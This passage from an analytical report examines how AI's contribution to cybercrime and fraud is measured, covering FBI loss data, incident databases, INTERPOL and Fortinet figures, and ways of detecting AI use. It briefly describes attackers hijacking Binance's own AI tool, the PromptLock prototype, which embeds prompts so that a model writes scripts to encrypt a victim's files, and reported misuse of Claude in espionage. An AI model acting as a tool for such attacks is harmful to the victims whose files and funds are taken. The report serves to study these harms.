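Both pairs of researchers compared crime before and after ChatGPT's release, but other large events also affected each data series. Chainabuse was a new and growing site in a market that had just suffered a major bankruptcy, so reports were likely to rise anyway. APWG's count fell when offenders lost a source of free domain names. Someone who fitted Luu and Samuel's equation to APWG's figures could well conclude, wrongly, that ChatGPT reduced phishing.

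Whether harm appears to rise or fall in a given period can also depend on the measure. In 2024, losses reported to the FBI rose by 33% while complaints fell slightly, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025). In 2025, losses reported to the FBI rose again, but a study supported by several financial companies put US fraud and scam losses at $38 billion, $9 billion less than in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline but the risks are growing*. Microsoft detected fewer phishing emails while APWG counted more phishing sites, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026).

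| Period | Measure that rose | Measure that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | Losses reported to the FBI, +33% | Complaints to the FBI, −2% |
| 2024 to 2025 | Losses reported to the FBI, +26% | Losses in the study covered by Biometric Update, −19% |
| April to June 2026 | Phishing sites counted by APWG, +31% | Phishing emails detected by Microsoft, −11% |

A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the figures could find support for either view.

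### How large an AI effect would have to be

Even if everyone used the same measure of harm, a modest AI effect would be hard to detect. The FBI's yearly totals give a rough idea of the difficulty.

| Year | Reported losses | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
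| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Growth averaged 39% a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far the individual years lie from the average) of 17.8 percentage points. If growth keeps varying in the same way, 95% of future years should fall within this distance of the average:

2.78 × 17.8 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 54 percentage points

The 2.78 is the standard multiplier for five observations, and the square root allows for uncertainty about the average. Growth in 2026 could therefore be anywhere from −15% to +93% without being unusual. Average growth from $20.9 billion would bring losses to about $29 billion. AI would have to add about $11 billion more, or 39% of that $29 billion, before losses exceeded the usual range.

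Only a very large effect would be visible in the FBI data. The FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 account for $893 million in losses, about 8% of the detection limit, so AI could have caused all of those losses without visibly changing the trend. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% increase in cybercrime worldwide would cost about $100 billion, a level that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic in their safety policies. A 20% increase in the FBI data would be about half the size needed to be detected.

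Using only the three latest growth rates lowers the limit to about 29 percentage points, or $6 billion. But ChatGPT was available throughout those three years. If AI was already adding to losses, its contribution is part of the baseline, and the test can detect only a further acceleration. Comparing growth before and after ChatGPT's release can't isolate AI's effect either. Average growth fell by about half, from 57% in 2021 and 2022 to 27% in the next three years, and the comparison can't separate any effect of AI from the other causes of that change.

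For some crimes the limit is even higher. Ransomware losses reported to the FBI fell by 79% in 2024 and then rose by 159% in 2025. Ransomware complaints grew much more steadily, by 12% and 14%, so a change would be easier to detect in the number of complaints than in the losses.

A few very large losses can dominate a total measured in money. Suppose US losses would normally grow by 26% a year, but the 2026 total also includes a single $6.3 billion theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. Growth would be 56% in 2026, then about 2% in 2027, because the 2027 total would be compared with a year that included the theft. Neither figure would measure the growth of ordinary fraud. Publishing the total with and without the largest cases would help, as would reporting the median loss, which a single theft hardly affects.

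### Why a flat total does not rule out uplift

AI can help offenders considerably without any rise in total harm. One reason is that banks use AI to prevent fraud, as in the invented country with 1,100 frauds. Federal Reserve Financial Services, which provides payment services to American banks, cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 76% of institutions named fraud-related uses as their most valuable opportunity for generative AI.

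However, the benefits and harms may fall on different people. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that most cybersecurity spending comes from large companies and rich countries. Losses could fall at a big bank and rise by the same amount at small clinics without changing the total.

Offenders can also move from one crime to another. APWG counted about as many phishing sites throughout 2025, but reported a sharp rise in scams on social media. In the second quarter of 2026, one of its members found 40% more phishing by text message than in the first. If AI makes it easier to hold convincing conversations on social media, some offenders may give up fake websites, and AI uplift would then lower the count of phishing sites.

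AI may also improve a step that wasn't limiting offenders. A gang that can launder the proceeds of only 100 frauds a month won't gain more victims by writing ten times as many messages. It might dismiss some of its writers and keep more of the money, but victims' losses wouldn't rise. If the gang later finds more bank accounts to move money through, the extra messages could lead to more frauds, and total harm might jump long after the gang began using AI.

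### Whether access to victims limits ransomware

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl apply this kind of reasoning to ransomware in *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They argue that ransomware groups already have more potential victims than they can attack, because so many organisations are poorly defended. They are responding to some people's fear that AI systems which find software vulnerabilities will give criminals many new victims.

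Lyne and MacColl's main example is the group Cl0p, which exploited a flaw in the MOVEit file-transfer software and stole data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. The group showed signs of struggling to manage so many. Lyne and MacColl also argue from history. Ransomware grew in the late 2010s using techniques that were nearly a decade old, but criminals had changed how they ran the business. They targeted organisations that could pay more, divided the work among specialists and collected payment in cryptocurrency. On this view, criminals change their methods when profits fall, and a new technology alone gives them little reason to do so.

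Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter more after the break-in than during it. Ransomware groups steal huge quantities of disorganised data and often lack the staff or the English skills to search it. One group, FulcrumSec, has used a language model to find material that would put pressure on a victim during negotiations. Leak Bazaar, a marketplace launched in March 2026, aims to make money from data stolen in earlier attacks.

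The recent figures fit this argument reasonably well. Ransomware groups named many more victims in 2025 without collecting much more money, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in getting victims to pay. But the argument also depends on an unlimited supply of victims, which exists only if all victims are alike. Companies that can afford a $20 million ransom are fewer and usually better defended than small firms, so access to them may well be scarce.

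If the work of handling victims limits ransomware groups, as the MOVEit case suggests, AI that negotiates with hundreds of victims at once could remove that limit. Access to victims' systems would then become more valuable, and tools that find vulnerabilities would matter more.

Several findings would count against Lyne and MacColl. The clearest would be that, after AI makes break-ins easier, the number of victims who pay rises and stays higher, with no change in the share who pay or in how groups handle victims. A longer list of names on leak sites would be weaker evidence, since refusals to pay also lengthen it. Some criminals sell access to networks they have already broken into. If access is plentiful, a further fall in its price should have little effect on the number of attacks, so a surge in attacks after prices fell would suggest that a lack of access had been holding groups back.

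### Better ways to test for an AI effect

One improvement is to compare a crime that AI should help with a control crime that it should affect much less. The estimate is then:

AI effect = growth in the exposed crime − growth in the control crime

A recession or a publicity campaign that raised the figures for both crimes by the same percentage would not affect the comparison. The comparison works only if the two crimes would have grown at the same rate without AI, which researchers can partly check by seeing whether they did so in earlier years.

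In the FBI's complaint counts, the apparent effect of AI depends heavily on which crimes are compared. Card and cheque fraud might serve as a control, since it often needs little conversation with the victim. Romance fraud and the impersonation of officials both depend on persuasion, so AI should make both easier.

| Crime | Complaints in 2023 | Complaints in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and cheque fraud (control) | 13,718 | 18,774 | +37% |
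| Romance fraud | 17,823 | 23,159 | +30% |
| Impersonation of officials | 14,190 | 32,424 | +128% |

The estimated AI effect is about −7 percentage points for romance fraud and about +90 for the impersonation of officials. Neither estimate is credible with only two years of data, and card fraud is an imperfect control because thieves can use AI to obtain card numbers.

A good control can also lower the detection limit. If the growth rates of two crimes vary equally and have a correlation of r, the limit for the difference is the original limit multiplied by √(2 × (1 − r)). With a correlation of 0.9, the 54-point limit in the FBI example would fall to about 24 points. With a correlation below 0.5, the control would add more noise than it removed.

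Researchers could also compare the growth of fraud in different languages. Many offenders have long been able to write fluent English, but few know Finnish. If AI removed that barrier, fraud should have grown faster in Finnish than in English after capable chatbots arrived. A worldwide rise in cryptocurrency prices would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. Comparing countries where an AI product is available with countries where it isn't would be less useful, because offenders can defraud people in other countries.

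Researchers can also compare groups that a tool reaches at different times. If a voice-cloning tool added Spanish in March and Polish in September, they could check whether phone fraud rose first in Spanish and then in Polish. A single unrelated event, such as the FTX bankruptcy, could not easily explain both rises. The method is harder to use when companies release new models every few months and offenders adopt them slowly, because the effects of different releases overlap.

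No study of cybercrime or fraud published in 2026 appears to have used such a design, but research on academic publishing offers a useful model. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) tests whether the number of mathematics papers rose more than other fields would predict. The researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other fields that had closely followed mathematics in the past. They fitted it on data up to December 2025, then compared it with the actual number of mathematics papers in the first eight months of 2026.

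Mathematics had 47,127 papers in those months, 11.9% more than the 42,113 in the synthetic version. The researchers then ran placebo tests, looking for similar breaks where they expected none. The same comparison for each of the three previous years gave gaps of 1.1%, 1.9% and −6.6%. Of the 15 fields they could test, mathematics had the largest break relative to its earlier error. The probability of it ranking first by chance is 1 in 15, or 0.067, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Changes in who submits papers, or when, could also have contributed.

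The break came in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. A study that tested for a jump in November 2022 would have found nothing, even if AI later had a substantial effect. For crime, too, the relevant date may be when AI becomes good enough for a particular task, or when offenders learn to use it well.

Researchers can choose from so many dates, crimes and measures that they could keep searching until they found a match. Registering predictions in advance would prevent this. Before a new model came out, they would publish which crime they expected to change, by how much and by when, and which measure and control they would use. Lukosiute and colleagues propose a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists to review evidence on AI and cybercrime regularly, and such a panel could judge the results. For ransomware, people who think access is scarce might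 predict that the number of paying victims will rise by at least 20% within a year of the release of a model much better at finding vulnerabilities. Lyne and MacColl's argument implies a much smaller change.

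## What do official and public counts of AI-related cases count?

Another way to measure AI misuse is to count the cases in which somebody has noticed AI, rather than look for its effect in total harm rates. Published counts differ widely. The FBI's figures for 2025 link AI to 2.2% of complaints about online crime, while INTERPOL linked it to 55% of cybercrime in Africa in the same year. Criminals may well use AI more in some places than in others, but the two organisations also counted different things.

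### The FBI's first AI category

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first in which it gave separate figures for AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The shares are small:

| | AI-related | All | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.877 billion | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |

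The FBI's AI label applies across crime types. When a victim describes a deepfake in an investment scam, the loss counts both as investment fraud and as AI-related. If AI were a separate crime type, its losses would rank sixth on the FBI's list, between romance fraud ($929 million) and the impersonation of officials ($798 million).

A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The label therefore depends largely on what victims write, and a reference to AI does not prove that the offender used it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* overstates the evidence by describing the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud".

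The category misses victims who never suspected AI, such as a widow who exchanged messages for months with a chatbot she took for a man. The FBI warned that its AI figures could be too low. But the category can also include frauds in which the offender used no AI, because AI is sometimes only what the offender claims to be selling. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes scams that promoted fake AI trading platforms. Those fraudsters did use deepfake videos, but others could sell the same fake platform with an ordinary advertisement, and a victim's complaint about the "AI trading bot" would still refer to AI.

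Both kinds of error affect the share of complaints with the label:

Share labelled = (share with AI × chance that the victim mentions it) + (share without AI × chance that the victim mentions AI anyway)

If offenders used AI in 20% of the frauds, 10% of those victims mentioned it, and 0.25% of the other victims mentioned AI by mistake, the FBI would label 2.2% of complaints as AI-related. It would also label 2.2% if offenders used AI in only 1% of the frauds, half of those victims mentioned it, and 1.7% of the others mentioned it by mistake.

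SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses that involved AI, because many victims don't notice the AI or don't file a complaint. But the figure isn't a floor for losses caused by AI, since some of these frauds might have succeeded without it.

The upper end is even less certain. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, point out that the FBI associates cryptocurrency investment fraud with AI-generated media. Victims reported losing $7.28 billion to this type of fraud in 2025. Counting all of that as AI-related would give a figure more than eleven times the $632 million for investment fraud.

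AI-related complaints also involve larger losses, about $39,900 on average compared with $20,700 for all complaints. About two-thirds of this gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which is very costly, makes up about 20% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without it, the averages are roughly $14,500 and $13,100. Even the remaining difference may have little to do with AI, since people who have lost a lot may describe the fraud in more detail and so be more likely to mention AI.

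The category has only one year of figures, so it can't yet show a trend. Growth in 2026 could also come from victims recognising and mentioning AI more often, just as better reporting can raise the FBI's totals.

### How a case drops out of an incident database

Public incident databases record AI harms worldwide, mostly from news reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case must pass through six stages to be included, and it can drop out at any of them.

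In a hypothetical fraud, an accountant at a small Portuguese company transfers €40,000 after a phone call that uses a clone of her boss's voice. The table follows 1,000 such frauds through the six stages, with invented percentages.

| Stage | What has to happen | Share that pass | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company notices the loss | 90% | 900 |
| Attribution | Someone realises that AI produced the voice | 30% | 270 |
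| Recording | Someone writes this down and keeps the record | 80% | 216 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a journalist or someone else who reports it | 20% | 43 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 22 |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | 90% | 19 |

Only 19 of the 1,000 frauds end up in the database, and that number would double if people recognised cloned voices twice as often.

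Some kinds of case are also more likely than others to be lost at each stage. Mengesha and colleagues judge that a database is most likely to include a sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk about it. A fake video of a famous businessman is therefore much more likely to be included than a thousand invoices forged with a chatbot's help. Secrecy also keeps some cases out, such as terrorism cases that governments don't disclose for reasons of national security.

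### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The two best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. The OECD monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

Volunteers send articles, legal filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The database's definition of an incident covers alleged harm and near misses, so an entry doesn't mean anyone has proved the allegation. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, so if a few of the most active contributors lost interest in fraud, the number of recorded frauds could fall.

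The OECD monitor is largely automatic. Language models sort groups of news articles about the same event into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. The software handles articles in a moving window of four days, so later coverage can create another entry. A single deepfake fraud could appear as three incidents if the press covered the crime in January, an arrest in March and a trial in November.

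Some entries don't describe a single event. The monitor has one entry for INTERPOL's annual assessment of African cybercrime and another for Fortinet's annual report on cyberattacks around the world. In a simple count of entries, each counts the same as one fake video. The AI Incident Database also sometimes groups related events under one title, though its editors try to separate them.

Broad database entries can dominate counts of victims. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for deepfake investment scams. It found 13 incidents in 2024, with an estimated 13 to 1,101 victims in total, and 21 in 2025, with an estimated 23 to 970,166. The number of incidents rose by 62%, but the upper estimate of victims rose almost 900-fold, probably because one or more of the 2025 entries covered a very large group of people.

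The language model seems to be a smaller source of error. Mengesha and colleagues checked its choices against those of human raters, using a score where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For injuries involving self-driving cars, the model's average agreement with people was 0.69, compared with 0.56 between the people themselves. For harmful chatbot conversations, the scores were 0.81 and 0.68. They had only three or four raters for each subject and didn't test the model on cybercrime, where AI use is often much less obvious.

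### INTERPOL's figure of 55%

The claim that AI was involved in 55% of African cybercrime comes from a survey of police forces and other authorities. INTERPOL sent the survey to 49 countries, and 36 replied. The response rate was 94% in West Africa but 56% in East Africa.

INTERPOL reports that 55% of cases in 2025 "involved AI in some capacity", but this probably means that about 20 of the 36 countries said they saw AI in their cases at least occasionally. The 55% is made up of 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently", and a single case can't involve AI occasionally. The accompanying chart also has "rarely", "never" and "not sure", which suggests that INTERPOL asked each country how often it saw AI in its cases. The percentages also fit a count of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and 3 of 36 is 8%.

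On that reading, the share of crimes that involved AI could be far below 55%. Suppose all 36 countries had the same number of cases. If AI appeared in 30% of cases in the 3 "frequently" countries, 5% in the 17 "occasionally" countries and none in the other 16, the overall share would be (3 × 30% + 17 × 5%) ÷ 36, or about 5%.

The share could also be higher than reported, because many police forces are poorly equipped to recognise AI. INTERPOL found that only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and that most frontline officers had no training in recognising AI-generated content. The survey is reasonable evidence that police in many African countries encounter AI in their work, but it can't be used to estimate how often criminals use AI.

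As others repeated it, an answer about how often police saw AI became a claim about what caused the crimes. INTERPOL (2026) stated in its press release that AI "is enabling" 55% of reported cybercrimes. Infosecurity Magazine wrote in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* that AI-driven crime "accounts for" 55%, and JURIST wrote in *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026) that AI "drives" over 55%.

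The OECD monitor's machine-written entry, *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), attributes $484 million in losses to criminals' use of AI, but INTERPOL gives that amount as the total for all reported cybercrime, whether or not it involved AI.

Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL attributes the increase mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. But in 2025 an INTERPOL operation broke up a network based in Zambia that had taken $300 million from 60,000 victims. If the 2025 totals include that network, the rise in losses would be entirely due to one investigation, since the remaining $184 million is slightly less than the 2024 total.

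### Fortinet's 389% rise in ransomware victims

The 389% increase covers all ransomware victims, whether or not AI was involved. Fortinet counted 7,831 victims for its 2026 report, up from "approximately 1,600" for the previous one (Seals, 2026, *Fortinet 2026 Global Threat Landscape Report Reveals a Surge in AI-Enabled Cybercrime*).

Other trackers found much smaller increases between 2024 and 2025: 50% at Chainalysis, over 40% at TRM Labs and 14% in complaints to the FBI. Fortinet's later figure roughly fits those from Chainalysis and TRM Labs, but its earlier one does not. If victims rose by 40% to 50% to reach 7,831, the previous year's total would have been 5,200 to 5,600.

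Leak-site counts by Check Point Research also suggest that 1,600 is too low. It found 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024. It later reported about 1,600 victims in the second quarter of 2025, a monthly rate 6% below the average for the preceding year. That average works out at about 570 a month, or 6,800 a year. The periods don't match Fortinet's exactly, but a shift of a few months can't easily explain a fourfold difference.

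The most likely explanation for most of the 389% increase is that Fortinet's two figures aren't comparable. The company may have added sources, changed its definition of a victim or used a different period. TechInformed notes that the 2026 report covers either 2025 or the latest twelve months available, depending on the dataset.

Fortinet stated only that AI-enabled crime contributed to the increase. The OECD's entry attributes the whole increase to AI and lists WormGPT and FraudGPT, two text generators for criminals, among the tools responsible. But Fortinet's *Global Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2025) had already listed both among the tools criminals were using in 2024, so they could explain a jump in 2025 only if criminals began to use them much more or much better.

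TechInformed reports that Fortinet detected 25% more attempts to exploit known flaws, but 45% fewer scans for vulnerable systems and 22% fewer attempts to guess passwords. Scanning might have fallen because criminals used AI to choose their targets more carefully, but the same figures could have arisen without AI.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to avoid drawing conclusions directly from incident counts. Analysts first write a precise question in a standard form: among a group that has a certain opportunity to suffer harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? They then estimate the growth of harm and the growth of exposure separately:

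Change in harm per exposure = growth factor of harm ÷ growth factor of exposure

The result places the harm in one of four categories.

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

Self-driving cars are an example with good data. American companies must report crashes, and reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, a factor of 1.9. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose by a factor of 3.3. Harm per mile therefore fell to 0.58 of its 2024 level (1.9 ÷ 3.3), so the trend is classed as mitigating even though reported crashes nearly doubled. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give this classification a probability of 91%.

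For crime, both halves of the calculation are much weaker. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many of the Americans who encounter investment scams with deepfakes lose money each year. They concluded, with low confidence, that the harm was increasing. Their main evidence was that total investment-fraud complaints to the FBI had risen by a factor of 1.5, from about 48,000 to 73,000. Since the FBI had no AI category for 2024, the researchers had to assume that the share involving deepfakes had not fallen enough to cancel out the increase.

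Even a low-confidence estimate of the number of victims may not be justified. About 4,400 investment-fraud complaints in 2025 referred to AI. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues mention a possible 1.24 million victims, about 280 times that number. They get this figure by taking all complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud and assuming that only about one victim in twenty complains. Under their own rules, analysts should decline to estimate a quantity if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

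To measure exposure, Mengesha and colleagues would need to know how many deepfake investment scams Americans encountered, including those they ignored. The available substitutes are figures from security companies, such as a 1,300% increase in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres. Given a 50% rise in harm, harm per exposure fell by a quarter if exposure to investment scams only doubled (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75), but rose by a quarter if exposure grew by 20% (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely that exposure grew faster than harm, perhaps because people are learning to recognise such scams, but they label the trend "unclassifiable".

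They reached the same verdict on AI-enabled attacks that cause data breaches at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees. The incident databases were of little use, with one matching case in the first year and two in the second in the AI Incident Database, and three and four in the OECD monitor. Verizon's collection of investigated incidents has more cases, but it doesn't separate breaches that involved AI from the rest. It also gave contradictory trends:

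| Data breaches in Verizon's collection | Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large financial firms | 117 | 50 | −57% |
| All financial firms | 927 | 1,300 | +40% |

Mengesha and colleagues think the fall at large firms probably reflects changes in who contributed data. Verizon also didn't know the size of the firm in most of the breaches, so some large firms may be missing from the first row. In an April 2026 version of their paper, Mengesha and colleagues had judged with medium confidence that harm was increasing, because breaches at large firms had risen from 87 to 117 in the previous pair of years, but that conclusion didn't hold after one more year of data.

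Exposure was also hard to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues put the number of large financial firms worldwide at between 1,500 and 2,500, but they needed the number of attacks on those firms, including attacks that failed or went unnoticed. They expect that the number of attacks and criminals' use of AI have both grown, but they cannot tell by how much.

To fill one gap, they assume that practically every sophisticated attack on the financial sector now involves AI at some step. If that is true, counting AI-enabled attacks is almost the same as counting all sophisticated attacks in the sector, so researchers are again measuring total harm.

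### The Binance theft and the victim's own AI

Even when the facts of a crime are fully known, it may be unclear whether to count it as AI-related. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, which Futurism described that month, found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

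The theft meets a broad definition of AI-involved harm because the attackers used AI at one step. It would also fit the definitions of both incident databases, which don't require the offender to have supplied the AI. But someone studying what criminals gain from chatbots might reasonably exclude it.

Whether AI caused the loss depends on what the attackers needed from the tool. If they mainly needed its access to Binance's systems, an ordinary program with the same permissions might have worked as well. If they relied on its ability to interpret instructions, AI may have been essential. In either case, blocking the attackers from every commercial chatbot might not have prevented the theft, but giving Binance's tool fewer permissions might have.

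The theft is about seven times the $893 million in the FBI's AI category for 2025. If the FBI included the theft in the category for 2026 and other AI-related losses stayed the same, the total would grow by about 700%.

A simple remedy would be to record whose AI was involved and what it did. Separate labels could mark AI that the offender used, AI belonging to the victim that the offender hijacked, and nonexistent AI that a fraudster advertised. An AI company studying misuse of its chatbot could then exclude the Binance theft, and a bank deciding how much access to give its own AI tools could look for similar cases.

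## What evidence from an attack can show that AI was used?

Investigators can sometimes prove that an offender used AI. The best proof is malicious software that contains instructions to an AI model, or a saved conversation between the offender and a chatbot. Most attacks leave neither, so victims and security companies have to judge from weaker signs, such as polished writing or unusual speed, which people and ordinary software can also produce.

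The table ranks the evidence investigators can find in an attack or in the offender's possession. AI companies also hold records of what their users do.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or calls to a model inside malware | The software relies on AI when it runs | The author may be a researcher, and there may be no victims |
| Seized devices and chat logs | What the offender asked for, and when | The offender may not have used the answers |
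| Synthetic audio or video | Somebody generated the voice or face | Mimicry and ordinary editing can look or sound similar |
| Negotiation transcripts | What criminals claim about AI, or text that AI may have written | Criminals lie and boast |
| Style of code or text | AI probably wrote part of it | Some people write in the same style |
| Speed or scale | Somebody automated the work | Ordinary scripts are fast too |

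If the question were how much AI helped, chat logs would come first, because they can reveal what the offender could not do alone.

### Prompts inside malware and the case of PromptLock

A prompt is the text used to instruct an AI model. A program that uses a model during an attack has to contain its prompts or fetch them from somewhere, and an analyst who finds them can be almost certain that the program uses AI. If an offender instead has AI write a program in advance, the finished program contains no prompts.

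On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to have them checked. The program contained fixed prompts for an open-weight OpenAI model, which responded by writing short scripts that searched the victim's files, copied some and encrypted them. ESET had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and considered it a proof of concept.

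Md Raz, a doctoral student at NYU, and his colleagues built PromptLock to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They called it Ransomware 3.0. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, where ESET found it without knowing its origin. After the researchers contacted ESET, the company added an update on 3 September but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

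ESET correctly described how the program worked, but investigators could not tell from the prompts who had written it or whether it had any victims. They would have needed other evidence, such as a ransom payment or a complaint from a company whose files had been encrypted.

The correction didn't reach everyone. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for the prototype, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), which acknowledges that it caused no actual harm, but anyone who counts all the monitor's entries as attacks will include it. Months after ESET's update, David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro still listed PromptLock among examples of "attackers experimenting with AI" in a Tech Monitor article.

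### Chat logs and cloned voices

A seized laptop can connect a particular person to a specific use of AI. The evidence is strongest when the same text appears in the offender's chat history and later in a victim's inbox. Without such a match, a chat log is weaker evidence that AI was used in the attack, because someone might ask a chatbot for malicious code, find that it doesn't work and buy a ready-made kit instead.

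Police also get logs only from offenders they catch, who may be less careful than the rest. A fraudster who deletes each conversation, or runs an open-weight model without saving anything, may leave no sign of AI use on their laptop.

It is hard to show that a fake phone call used AI, partly because victims rarely record the call. If an accountant transfers money after a call that seemed to come from her boss, the boss can say that he never rang. This shows that someone impersonated him, but not whether the caller used AI. If a recording exists, analysts can look for traces of speech synthesis, although a poor phone line can hide them.

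There is little evidence about how common such calls are. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, the researcher Asaf Cidon warned that voice cloning had become very cheap and would make impersonation much more effective once attackers adopted it widely. Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, had not seen voice or video deepfakes on a mass scale by early 2026, according to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026). But Hoxhunt's analysis of AI use covered emails and the web pages they link to, so it would have missed most fake calls.

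### AI in ransom negotiations

Some ransomware groups tell their victims that they have used AI. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes research by the security company GuidePoint on FulcrumSec, the group that searches stolen data with a language model. In June 2026 FulcrumSec claimed to have taken 700,717 files from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, including private AI models for drug discovery. It said that AI agents had analysed those models and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work. It first demanded $25 million.

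FulcrumSec has a reason to exaggerate its use of AI. A company may refuse to pay if it thinks thieves will never find the important documents in 1.3 terabytes of data. Claiming that AI has searched the data makes the threat more frightening, whether or not the claim is true.

Investigators can check some attackers' claims that they used AI. After breaching the technology company Avnet in October 2025, FulcrumSec said it had used ChatGPT to summarise the stolen data through Avnet's own OpenAI key (a code that gives software access to a paid account). If that is true, Avnet's account should show the usage, which would be much better evidence than FulcrumSec's claim.

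The evidence that another group, DragonForce, uses AI is weaker. The group told victims it had lawyers on staff, apparently to suggest that it understood the victims' legal duties after a leak. GuidePoint believes DragonForce uses language models to make such pressure plausible, but a criminal could also copy legal language from a law firm's website.

### The style of code and the speed of an attack

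Code can look AI-written if it is unusually tidy or has a comment explaining every step. Tech Monitor reports that researchers thought the ransomware group FunkSec had probably used generative AI to help develop its software. But style alone can't show who used the AI. An offender may have copied the code from an honest programmer who wrote it with a chatbot, and this becomes more likely as more ordinary software contains AI-written code.

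Speed is even weaker evidence, because criminals automated their work long before chatbots. A simple script can make thousands of login attempts in a minute. Sending victims thousands of different, sensible replies in eight languages would point more strongly to AI, but a large call centre with good templates might manage something similar.

The AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. It published no technical traces that outsiders could check, so they had little basis for telling whether the hackers had used an AI agent or a well-made script. The security expert Michał Woźniak dismissed the reported activity as "fancy automation".

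### How to correct for a detector's mistakes

Researchers have measured AI use most often in phishing email, because they can run detection software on huge numbers of messages. The security company LevelBlue explains that detectors measure how predictable each word is and how much the sentences vary in structure and length. AI text tends to be more predictable and more uniform. Detectors sometimes flag text that a person wrote, because some human writing, such as a bank's standard letter about an expired card, is also predictable and uniform.

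The share of emails that a detector flags is therefore not the share that AI wrote:

Flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The detection rate is the proportion of AI-written emails that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the proportion of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

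Suppose a detector flags 12% of phishing emails, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The true share is (12 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 9.3%. If the false-positive rate is 10%, the true share falls to 2.9%. In a sample of 1,000 emails, 120 of them flagged, the numbers are:

| | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that AI wrote | 93 | 29 |
| AI-written emails flagged | 75 | 23 |
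| Human-written emails flagged | 45 | 97 |
| Chance that AI wrote a flagged email | 62% | 19% |

An error of five percentage points in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by a factor of more than three. If the false-positive rate were 12%, false positives alone would account for every flag.

False positives matter less when AI text is common. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails and flags 51% of all emails. Raising its false-positive rate from 5% to 10% lowers the estimated share of AI-written emails only from 61% to 59%. The detection rate then matters more. If the detector catches only 60% of AI-written emails, with 5% false positives, the estimate rises from 61% to 84%.

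### The Columbia University and Barracuda study

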